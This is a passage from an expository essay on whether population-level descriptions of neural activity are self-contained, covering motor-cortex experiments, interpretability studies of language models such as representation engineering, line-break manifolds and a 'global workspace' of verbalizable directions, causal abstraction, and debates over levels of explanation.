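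These two manipulations are weaker evidence than they seem. Cortical cells may need steady background excitation to work at all, so removing it could stop a pattern even if the cortex generates that pattern itself. Strong enough stimulation would also push an autonomous system off course. Magnusson and Leventhal compare the rotating cortical state to a pendulum, for which the effect of a push depends on its timing. If the state circles at distance 1 from the centre, a push that moves it outward by 0.2 increases the circle's radius to 1.2, while the same push half a turn later reduces it to 0.8.

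The last part of the study comes closest to testing closure. Simultaneous recordings from cortex and thalamus showed that thalamic activity and the current cortical state both predicted how cortical activity would change. If thalamic activity contributes information that the cortical state lacks, the cortical state is not closed by itself. Sauerbrei and colleagues concluded that several interacting regions generate the pattern.

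Other work in mice indicates that neither the state of motor cortex nor its input alone determines movement. In *A cerebellar-thalamocortical pathway drives behavioral context-dependent movement initiation* (2021), cells in one layer of motor cortex changed their activity much less when the thalamic signal was missing, and too little to trigger a learned push. Activating the pathway with light started the push without any cue, but in a different behavioural context the same activation produced highly variable limb movements.

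### What small deviations reveal

Another method tries to separate recurrence from input without interfering with the brain. Aniruddh Galgali and colleagues (2023) used the fact that no two trials of the same task are identical. Suppose the activity follows

x′ = A x + u,

and the input u is the same on every trial of one kind. The average over those trials, m, follows the same rule, m′ = A m + u. Subtracting one from the other leaves the deviation e = x − m, which follows

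e′ = A e.

The input has cancelled out. If the average path rotates but the deviations don't, the rotation probably comes from the input.

Galgali and colleagues applied this to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged a stimulus and reported their decision with an eye movement. Deviations from the average path always faded, but the way they faded changed during the trial. The average activity rotated strongly during the eye movements, and the researchers attributed these rotations to input from other areas.

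Real inputs also vary from trial to trial, and that variation doesn't cancel. In the two-variable example, if x₁ is the recorded area and x₂ is a fluctuating input, predicting x₁ from itself gives a factor of 0.966 per step instead of the true 0.9. A deviation then seems to take about 20 steps to halve, when on its own it would take about 7. Galgali and colleagues found the same effect in simulations, and also found that an area without rotations of its own can seem to have them if its input area rotates. So deviations that rotate or persist are poor evidence of recurrence, though deviations that fade without rotating are fairly good evidence against it.

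*Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* (2015) fitted linear dynamics to motor cortex activity in single trials of reaching. The fitted dynamics had similar properties from day to day, which would be unlikely if the method were fitting noise. But they also included substantial decay. If activity halved every 100 milliseconds, for example, a sixteenth would remain after a 400-millisecond reach and almost nothing after a two-second movement. Such dynamics could shape a quick reach but would need continuing input to sustain a long one.

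### Running a trajectory backwards

In *Dynamical Constraints on Neural Population Activity* (2025), Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues asked whether monkeys can change the order in which their neural activity unfolds. They recorded about 90 neural units in motor cortex and let the monkeys control a cursor with this activity. They first found the paths that the population state took naturally, then challenged the monkeys to produce other paths, including the natural ones in reverse.

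The monkeys couldn't reverse the path, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, the display showed the monkeys how their activity would have to change and they could earn a reward for changing it. This result goes further than the earlier finding that monkeys struggle to leave the manifold, because a reversed path contains only states that the animal normally visits, in a new order.

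If the state normally changes by dx/dt = M x, running it backwards requires dx/dt = −M x, so the input would have to supply the difference, −2 M x. That input is twice as strong as the normal change and opposes it at every moment. So if the internal dynamics are strong, we should expect the monkey to fail to reverse the state's path. If motor cortex merely followed commands from elsewhere, and the monkey could vary those commands freely, reversal should have been easier.

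But inputs to motor cortex can also follow a fixed order. González-Pereyra, Sánchez-Lobato and colleagues (2024), in *Preconfigured cortico-thalamic neural dynamics constrain movement-associated thalamic activity*, stimulated motor cortex in 18 mice with pulses of light and recorded the response of the motor thalamus. The thalamic cells fired in a fixed sequence that lasted about 300 milliseconds, whether the pulses came 300 or 500 milliseconds apart. The sequence was almost the same in three mice tested again under anaesthesia. A loop through the thalamus that responds to cortex in a stereotyped way would also make a trajectory hard to reverse. The experiment with monkeys therefore shows that something constrains the order of the activity, but not that the constraint lies in motor cortex.

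The study also covers only a short period of learning. In a commentary on it, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) describes the result as showing that the patterns cannot change rapidly. The order of the patterns might change with several days of practice, as the limits of the manifold did in Oby's earlier work.

### Input from the arm

Three studies from 2026 examine inputs during movement more closely. In *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex*, Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026) cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb in 14 mice, leaving the nerves to the muscles intact, and compared these mice with 23 others. All the mice had learned to reach for a sensor whenever they chose. The mice with cut sensory nerves still reached as far as before, but less often (4.3 times a minute against 7.2) and more slowly (a peak speed of 28.5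 centimetres per second against 42.4), and their reaches took almost twice as long.

The researchers measured the voltage inside 22 motor cortex cells in each group. The voltage began to change about 0.45 seconds before a movement in intact mice, but only about 0.15 seconds before in mice without sensation. The change before movement was also larger in intact mice, at 2.03 millivolts against 0.63. On the autonomous account, activity before a movement sets the starting state. At least in these mice, part of that activity seems to come from the limb, perhaps because muscles tense slightly before the movement becomes visible.

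Sensation did not explain everything, since both groups showed the general shift in cortical activity between rest and movement, with weaker slow fluctuations and stronger fast ones. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the brain generates this shift internally, though "internally" includes regions outside motor cortex. The mice also chose when to move, whereas the monkeys in the classic experiments waited for a signal, so the activity before movement may not be the same phenomenon in both.

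Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) make a stronger claim in a preprint, *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*. They found that populations in motor cortex go through a series of distinct states during a reach. They then built networks combining artificial connections with recorded firing rates, which reproduced the activity of individual cells and the switches between states. In the model, the switches came from external cells that were active in episodes, not from processing within motor cortex. Since some input can make almost any set of connections fit a given recording, the result depends on how well the data constrained the connections. Schwartz and colleagues call continuous input a "plausible agent", and a model of this kind can't establish more than that.

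### Movements that last for seconds

In a study by Yin and colleagues, two people with spinal cord injuries controlled a cursor through electrodes in their motor cortex by attempting to use a game controller's stick. The researchers made the same movement quick or slow by changing how fast the cursor responded. On average, one participant took 0.43 seconds to reach the target in the quick condition and 1.91 in the slow one, and the other took 0.79 and 2.07.

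Quick and slow movements in the same direction started from similar population states. In both, the state changed rapidly at first. Its speed then fell by about 92%, nearly to its level between trials, while the cursor was still moving. The state settled away from its resting position and stayed there until the participant reached the target.

That is hard to reconcile with the simplest autonomous rule, dr/dt = A r + b. If disturbances die out under this rule, activity always settles to the same resting state, r = −A⁻¹b. But the participants moved the cursor to targets in several directions, and the decoder got the direction from the activity, so the settled states must have differed between directions. A steady input that depends on the target would easily produce these differences by shifting the resting state. Yin and colleagues favour that explanation, and point out that the input cannot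 be sensation from the moving limb, which is absent when a person controls a cursor this way.

But a non-linear network could hold several states without input. One that Dinc and colleagues trained to remember two binary signals had four stable states and stayed in whichever one it had reached. The steady phase therefore rules out a stable linear rule but leaves open whether motor cortex holds the direction itself or receives it throughout. Activity at the end of the movement more clearly depended on input, because the participants relaxed when they saw the cursor touch the target, and the state at the start of the movement could not contain that information.

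### Where the state is enough

Defenders of autonomy mostly restrict the claim to quick reaches that an animal has already prepared. The best observational support is that motor cortex shows little tangling, as Abigail Russo and colleagues reported in 2018. Activity is tangled when two nearly identical states head in different directions, as they also would if closure failed. Low tangling means that, in the experiments so far, the current state predicts much of where activity will go next. It doesn't show that the cortex produces this activity without outside input, because well-organised input could also keep activity untangled.

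Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, asked when preparing a movement is worthwhile. They simulated 200 cells of motor cortex that drove an arm to one of eight targets. The model could reach the targets with input either only before the movement or only during it, so we can't tell from a successful reach which strategy an animal uses.

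The researchers then looked for the input that reached the target quickly with the least effort. When the delay before the movement was longer than about 300 milliseconds, the best solution used 1.3 times as much input for preparation as for the movement itself, so about 43% of the total input came during the movement. Preparation made the solution more efficient because the network's own dynamics could then produce part of the activity needed. Recurrence therefore matters a great deal in the model, but the activity is still not autonomous. The exact share depends on how the researchers weighted effort against accuracy, and the model was given the timing of the signal to move in advance.

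A second defence gives up autonomy but keeps closure by including the inputs in the description. Schimel and colleagues note that the dynamical system may extend beyond motor cortex, and the proofs by Dinc and colleagues also allow for inputs. This is reasonable, but if any change that the cortical state fails to predict counts as input, no recording could contradict the claim. To test it, someone must measure the inputs independently, as Sauerbrei and colleagues began to do with the thalamus, and check whether the cortical state and those inputs together predict the next cortical state.

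Prediction can also fail because too few cells were recorded. In a simple model, Dinc and colleagues found that the error in estimating the latent dynamics grows in proportion to their timescale and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded cells, as long as those cells are a small fraction of the population. Dynamics ten times slower would need a hundred times as many cells for the same accuracy. They suggest that thousands of cells may be enough to read out the current state, but predicting the state seconds ahead may take millions.

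On present evidence, the state of motor cortex comes closest to predicting its own future when monkeys make prepared reaches that last a few hundred milliseconds and nothing disturbs the arm. Even then, the prediction may depend on loops through the thalamus and the arm that the experiment leaves intact. Feedback is fast enough to matter during such reaches. Studies that Kalidindi and colleagues review found that signals from a push to the arm reach motor circuits in about 20 milliseconds and produce a goal-directed response in as little as 60.

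The current state of motor cortex is not enough to predict its future during movements that respond to events. A load on the arm or a target reached after two seconds adds information that the starting state didn't contain. The same is probably true of grasping. A study that found only weak rotations during grasping reported that motor cortex then behaves much like somatosensory cortex, which depends mainly on signals from the body.

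Stepping over an obstacle also requires input to the motor cortex. Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei (2025), in *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, found that when mice do this, their motor cortex carries one signal linked to how close the obstacle is and another that follows the stepping rhythm of the spinal cord. The cortex has to receive both, because the spinal cord produces the rhythm largely on its own. The obstacle signal survived when the researchers removed either touch or sight, so it doesn't depend on either sense alone.

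As in the two-unit networks, pushing the activity is a milder test of closure than changing the rule it follows, for instance by silencing the thalamus. In simulations, Fehrman and Meliza used a linear model of a spiking network's latent variables to choose images that pushed its latent state along a planned path. This worked even though the model did not match the network's true dynamics, because the controller checked the state at every step and corrected its errors. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence of closure than a correct prediction made in advance.

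An experimenter could test closure most directly by disturbing activity outside the latent dimensions during a reach, as in the two-variable example, and checking whether activity within them stays on course. The experiments described here disturbed whole populations or their inputs. They showed that motor cortex depends on the rest of the brain, but not whether the few dimensions researchers usually keep are closed with respect to the rest of motor cortex.

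## Population-level descriptions of language models

In a language model, researchers can change the activity along a few chosen directions, keep the rest of the population state as it was, and see what the network does next. The studies of motor cortex did not do this. Much of this work on language models took its outlook from neuroscience.

### Reading and steering a direction

Barack and Krakauer (2021) described two views of cognition. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual cells, and the Hopfieldian view explains it by spaces of population activity. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side and proposed a Hopfieldian counterpart for language models. They analyze the activity of a whole layer without analyzing the units and connections that produce it.

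They argued in part that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, and that a purely circuit-based explanation can't account for this. That conclusion is too strong, because McGrath and colleagues traced much of the compensation for removed layers to particular later layers, which a circuit can include as backups.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the procedure into reading and control. To read a concept such as honesty, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in that respect, for example by asking the model to answer honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. They record a layer's activity as the model processes each prompt. Then they find a direction by fitting a simple linear model to the differences in activity within the pairs, for example by taking the first principal component. The position of new activity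 along this direction is a score for honesty.

Suppose a layer has two units, and two honest prompts produce the states (4, 3) and (2, 4), while the paired dishonest prompts produce (2, 2) and (0, 3). Both differences are (2, 1), so we use that as the honesty direction. We score a new state by multiplying its entries by 2 and 1 and adding the products, so (1, 1) scores 3. We control the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the state while the model is running. Adding it once turns (1, 1) into (3, 2), which scores 8, and the later layers use this new state as their input.

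The direction captures whatever consistently differs between the two sets of prompts. If the dishonest prompts also happened to be ruder, the direction would mix honesty with politeness, much as the chip's transistors looked tuned to brightness because brightness varied with the stage of the game. Steering helps check for this, and Zou and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

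None of this required any knowledge of units or heads, and a population-level description may be enough for monitoring or adjusting a model. But we can steer a model along a direction without knowing which components write to that direction, which read from it, or what the model computes with it.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, predicts line breaks in documents with lines of a fixed width. The model does this well, although it receives text only as tokens and is not told how many characters each token has. To place a line break correctly, it needs the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word.

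The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activity in an early layer for each character count within a line, from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. In that six-dimensional space, the averages lie along a twisting curve, and position along the curve corresponds to the count. This is a neural manifold in much the same sense as in motor cortex. Ten sparse autoencoder-style features also cover the curve, each active over a range of counts (35 to 55, for example), much as place cells cover the locations on a track.

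Two interventions showed that the model uses this space. When Gurnee and colleagues set the activity in it to zero, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt in which the current line had 42 characters and replaced the activity in just these six dimensions with its average for other character counts, which was enough to change whether the model ended the line.

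To work out how much room is left on the line, the model compares the current count with the line width. The activity at each line break represents, on another curve, the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads compare the two. A head multiplies the current state by one weight matrix and the states at earlier positions by another, and takes most of its information from the positions where the two results are most similar.

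A simplified version with circles instead of twisting curves shows how an attention head can detect that a line is about to end. The current count i sits at an angle of 2i degrees, and the line width k at 2k degrees. The similarity of the two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when i equals k. If the head first rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the similarity is highest when k is i + 5, meaning five characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width.

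If the model stored the character count and the line width as single numbers, an attention head could not use them to detect that a line is nearly full. The head could only multiply the two numbers, and 90 × 120 is larger than 45 × 50, although the first line has 30 characters left and the second has five.

The real heads do something very similar. Before a head applies its weights, the directions representing counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

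One of these heads can't give an accurate estimate alone, because it responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model combines several heads with different amounts of rotation, which together give an accurate estimate over the whole range. In later layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

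The population account therefore had to include attention heads. The curve shows what the model represents, and changing it changes the model's decision, but a head's weights carry out the rotation. Heads also build the curve, with five heads in the first layer each writing along a nearly straight line and their outputs forming a curve only when added together.

Knowing the heads also led the researchers to a prediction they could not have made from the curve alone. Some of these heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also respond to the characters "@@", which mark sections in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the 42-character prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads responded to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tested had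 a moderate effect. Only a few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were also related to code or separators.

The features helped Gurnee and colleagues work out which quantities to look for. They had first tried to find the mechanism by training linear readouts and swapping activity, but had made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. Once they had found the curves, they could replace many interactions between features with a few rotations. They call the extra complexity of a description that stops at the features a "complexity tax". They also had an advantage that researchers often lack, because characters are easy to count. For a concept that is harder to measure, researchers might not know how to lay out the curve.

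### Words the model could say

The second result concerns a much larger part of the model's processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, takes its main idea from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space from which many of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

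They began by finding directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the state of that layer at position t, and h_final(t′) is the state of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative shows how a small change in the first affects the second. They averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns the last state into scores for words, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. They call these the J-lens vectors.

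There are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, so the tokens' vectors together can cover nearly the whole space. But usually only about 25 are noticeably active at once, and the researchers define the J-space as the set of states that a small number of these vectors can produce. At any moment it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity, so a method that kept only the directions of greatest variance could easily discard it.

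One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens vector for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and changed nothing else, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

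They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. They estimated how the model represents each unspoken concept by averaging its activity over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically had only 10 to 15% of the variance. These are the results of swapping each part on 90 questions:

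| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| Part of the representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row is close to the test of closure that the motor cortex studies lack. The remainder influences the answer, but almost entirely by changing the J-space later on. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the swaps working only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", which was a concern because the researchers chose the vectors for their effect on output words.

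For other tasks, the J-space is not enough. The researchers returned to the line-breaking task and compared how the model behaved on eleven passages when it continued the text and when it had to state the length of a line. While it continued the text, numbers were almost absent from the J-space, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When it had to state the length, the numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer in one passage from 46 to 65. So the model used the count in both cases, but the J-space carried it only when the task required a report or a further calculation. Someone who tracked only the J-space could not predict where the lines end.

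Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position similarly affected some tasks more than others. At its strongest, this removal reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider almost to zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and find answers in a passage about as well as before. The removal also hurt arithmetic more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps.

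The researchers found the vectors and predicted the effects of the swaps without identifying any heads or sparse features. The derivatives do depend on all the weights in the later layers, but J condenses them into one table per layer. But to explain how the contents of the J-space reach other positions, the researchers had to look at heads. They found that about 1% of the heads in the relevant layers are especially good at copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. In one experiment, they injected a concept into the model's activity and asked it whether it noticed anything. Silencing the copying heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%, while silencing the same number of random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, silencing the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

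### Testing an algorithm against a network

These experiments swap something inside a network and check whether the result fits a higher-level account. Causal abstraction turns that into a formal test. It requires an algorithm with named variables and a map τ that translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change.

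Changing the network's activity and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. The closure condition CA = FC also requires two routes to agree, but only when the network runs undisturbed.

Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first calculates s = a + b and then s + c. It has two hidden units,

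h₁ = 2a + 2b + c and h₂ = a + b + 2c,

and outputs (h₁ + h₂)/3, which is the correct sum. Neither unit is equal to s, but the map

s = (2h₁ − h₂)/3, c = (2h₂ − h₁)/3

recovers both variables. For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the units are 10 and 11, so s is 3, c is 4 and the output is 7. Now take the value of s from another set of inputs, 5, 1 and 2, where it is 6. In the algorithm, replacing 3 with 6 gives 6 + 4 = 10. In the network, the state with s = 6 and c = 4 is (16, 14), and its output is 30/3 = 10. The two routes agree, and they would for any other values.

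A claim can also fail this test. Suppose we claim that h₁ alone represents s, and we copy only h₁ from the second set of inputs, where it is 14. The state becomes (14, 11) and the output is 8⅓ instead of 10, so the claim is wrong.

Another algorithm, which first calculates b + c and then adds a, also fails. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4 both produce the state (10, 11), but b + c is 6 for the first and 5 for the second, and no map can translate one state into two values.

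### When the map does the work

We can add a third hidden unit that equals a but has no connection to the output. The network's answers don't change, but its state now determines b + c, which is (h₁ + h₂)/3 − h₃. For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, we can set b + c to 8 while keeping a at 1 and c at 4 by moving the state to (14, 13, 1). The output is 9, as the rival algorithm predicts, so adding the unconnected unit is enough for the rival to pass the test.

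That map was linear. If the third unit held a scrambled code for a, such as 0.3 for 1, 0.9 for 2 and 0.1 for 3, a linear map could not recover a, but a look-up table could. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The paper's definition of a match requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs on the inputs in question, so "any algorithm" means any way of arriving at those outputs.

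Two of the assumptions explain why the proof works:

- Different inputs always produce different hidden states. A map can then look up which input the network received, and assign the state whatever values the algorithm's variables have for that input. The two-unit network violated this assumption, which is why it could rule out the rival.
- From the hidden layer, the rest of the network can produce every possible output. Whatever answer the algorithm gives after a change, there is then some hidden state from which the network gives the same answer, and the map can choose that one.

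Large networks probably meet the first assumption most of the time, since two different inputs would have to produce exactly the same list of thousands of numbers to violate it.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks and measured how often a swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a complex enough map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that does this task. So did the smallest trained Pythia models, although they can't do the task. In those cases the computation must have come from the map.

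The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, looks for a rotation of a layer's activity after which separate groups of coordinates represent the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof does not cover linear maps. But they object that linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and that this assumption doesn't come from causal abstraction. Without it, they see no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against its accuracy.

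Evidence can partly settle whether that assumption is true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. It also notes that some neuroscientists find linear maps between brains and models too permissive, while others find them too restrictive. The line-counting curve is at most a partial exception, because the six dimensions it bends through form a flat subspace. A linear map can isolate that subspace, and researchers can swap the count by swapping the activity there.

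The rival algorithm for addition passed even with a linear map, so restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. That example suggests also removing the part of the state that the map relies on and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. In this case, removing the third unit changes nothing.

Another safeguard is to measure how complex the map has to be. Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model trains, simpler maps are enough to produce a perfect match. A simple map that works on a trained network but fails on a randomly initialized one is evidence that training put the structure there.

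Researchers can also choose the map before they test it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the average activity for each character count before substituting it, and derived the J-lens vectors from the model's derivatives on general text. They did not adjust either map to make the swaps succeed, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to do so. A failed swap is harder to interpret with a map chosen in advance. When swapping "spider" for another animal fails, as it did on 30% of such questions in the larger models, the model may be reaching the answer another way, or the J-lens vector may poorly match the model's own representation of the animal.

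## Whether neuroscience favours one level of description

Swapping activities can show whether a particular description fits a particular network. Neuroscientists and philosophers have also argued about which kind of description explains thinking in general.

### Circuits and spaces

Barack and Krakauer define cognition as computation over representations, and they demand more of a representation than most neuroscientists do. It must carry information about something, but it must also be something that can be right or wrong, and that can occur without its usual cause. Activity in temporal cortex that follows a picture of an aeroplane would qualify only if it could arise with no aeroplane in view, for example while someone plans a trip.

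Barack and Krakauer's example of Sherringtonian explanation is a task in which monkeys watch a field of dots, many moving at random, and judge which way the rest are moving. Cells in visual area MT respond to motion in particular directions. Cells in area LIP add up these signals over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the monkey moves its eyes to report its decision. A Hopfieldian describes the same decision as movement of the population state through a space, where one direction might represent the evidence about motion. Barack and Krakauer point out that many individual LIP cells don't add up evidence, although the total appears when researchers combine the cells' activity.

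Both sides agree that cells produce the activity but disagree about which facts come first in an explanation. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed and the glass's brittleness explain the break, and the glass's molecular structure explains the brittleness. For cognition, Barack and Krakauer compare neural spaces to the speed and brittleness, and cells and their connections to the molecules. On this view, a grid cell's tuning helps explain how the brain builds a space for navigation, and that space explains the navigation.

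The best evidence for the population level is the drop in dimensionality when Rigotti's monkeys made errors, because only a population has a dimensionality. Its proponents also argue that circuits of dedicated cells can't cover every combination of variables an animal may need. An animal that kept track of 20 two-valued variables would need 190 exclusive-or circuits just to have one for each pair.

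However, Barack and Krakauer concede that a population-level finding counts against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain it by local circuits fail. Rigotti and colleagues recorded cells without knowing how they were connected, so their data can't show that a circuit explanation fails. Barack and Krakauer also accept that cells and circuits may be enough to explain simple sensorimotor behaviour, which probably includes the crab's rhythm. The crab is therefore a weak test of their claim.

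A language model that counts characters is a harder case for the view that populations compute by general principles of networks and not by the detailed connections of their cells. Gurnee and colleagues explained the model's line breaks with curves in its activation space, but they could predict that "@@" would disrupt its count only because they knew which attention heads read the curves. If an explanation of a capacity should also cover how it fails, the connections sometimes belong at the same level of explanation as the space.

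### What mechanists require

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a dynamical model can predict well without explaining anything. In their view, a model explains only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of a mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism.

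One of their examples concerns people who wag both index fingers. They can move them as mirror images or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they start in parallel and speed up, they suddenly switch to mirror movement, but they don't switch the other way. A well-known model describes the difference in timing between the fingers, φ, by

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Mirror movement (φ = 0°) is always stable in this model. Parallel movement (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, and the model assumes that this ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the equation reproduces the switch from parallel to mirror movement. But none of its terms stands for a muscle, a neuron or a connection, so Kaplan and Craver think it describes the switch without explaining it.

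Population variables can meet this requirement too, so it doesn't favour single cells. The weighted sums in Dinc and colleagues' networks are population variables, and they correspond to a real part of the mechanism, the shared signal that drives every cell. Principal components of a recording may have no such role. Applying the requirement to motor cortex therefore depends on the unfinished experiment of disturbing the discarded dimensions.

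A mapping onto the parts of one system doesn't by itself explain why many different systems behave alike. Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of circuits with a normal rhythm, and listing the conductances of one circuit doesn't show what they all have in common. Kaplan and Craver can reply that a coarser account still refers to parts, the pacemaker and its two followers. That reply makes their position more flexible but leaves open how coarse the parts may be.

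### Choosing the level for each phenomenon

Pluralists do not pick a level in advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* turns this attitude into a procedure for both brains and artificial networks. It starts from a warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For example, the outcome of swapping activities can vary with how they altered the input and how they scored the effect. Five principles follow:

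1. Treat the choice of object (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a population) as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a system contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.
4. Find out how the roles of the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, then reconsider the choice of object.

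Research on human vision illustrates the second principle. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Artificial networks can similarly encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

The cases so far fit this position better than either a Sherringtonian or a Hopfieldian rule. Hubel and Wiesel learned a lot from the tuning of single cells, while the analysis of line breaks needed both a curve and the heads that rotate it. But the principles give no way to choose when descriptions at two levels both pass. Closure makes the first principle more precise, because a researcher can check whether lower-level variables improve the prediction of a higher-level one. However, the microprocessor's clock passes that check and does not explain the games, so the researcher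 has to decide what needs explaining before using any test to choose a level.

Image classifiers identify objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think researchers may be justified in describing this difference in either of two ways. We can say that classifiers and brains both recognise objects but use different algorithms, or that the classifier's task is to recognise textures, in which case it and the brain don't compute the same thing.

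### Paths through a network

Barack and Krakauer took part in a debate at the 2023 CCN conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) suggest in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* that the conflict between these views may disappear if researchers look at paths of several steps instead of single connections.

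The two-unit network [[0.5, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6]] shows what they mean. Unit 1 drives unit 2 directly with a weight of 0.2. In two steps it can also reach unit 2 by staying in unit 1 first (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10) or by staying in unit 2 afterwards (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). The total of 0.22 is the matching entry of the weight table multiplied by itself. Higher powers of the table give the longer paths, and Sharma and colleagues add them up, counting long paths for less:

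R = (αW)² + (αW)³ + …,

where W is the table of all the network's weights, scaled to keep the sum manageable, and α is 0.8. They stop at the longest path that the task allows.

Small recurrent networks were trained on noisy inputs that came in four groups. In one task, the network had to report the average of each group. The path totals from inputs to outputs correlated at 0.99 with the ideal solution, while the weights between the hidden units correlated with it at only 0.24. Three other tasks gave similar contrasts. When the useful signal arrived only at every other step, the group structure appeared clearly only in paths of matching lengths.

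The comparison with the hidden weights is weaker evidence than it appears. As in the two-unit network, relabelling the hidden units rearranges their weights without changing what the network does, so there was little reason to expect those weights to resemble the solution. The path totals are close to a linear estimate of what the network does to its inputs, so they should be nearly right in a network that has learned the task.

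In one paragraph, Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible reconciliation, in which local connections generate distributed patterns through many parallel paths. But Barack and Krakauer already accept that wiring helps produce the dynamics. They deny only that it comes first in an explanation of cognition, and totals over these paths don't settle that question. Sharma and colleagues also note that different connections can give the same totals, that their measure assumes activity spreads and leaks away in a particular way, and that their tasks were designed to be modular.

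### The argument from physics

Defenders of higher-level descriptions have a better precedent in physics. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Physicists call such a description an effective theory. They explain why these theories work mainly through the renormalization group, a procedure that averages over small neighbourhoods, rescales the result and repeats. Each repetition shrinks many of the differences between microscopic models, so very different materials can show the same large-scale behaviour.

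Effective theories work best when the parts are nearly interchangeable and the scales separate, meaning that the detail a theory leaves out changes much faster, or over much shorter distances, than what it keeps. Interchangeability is why the plain sum was closed in the two-unit networks whose units pass on equal totals.

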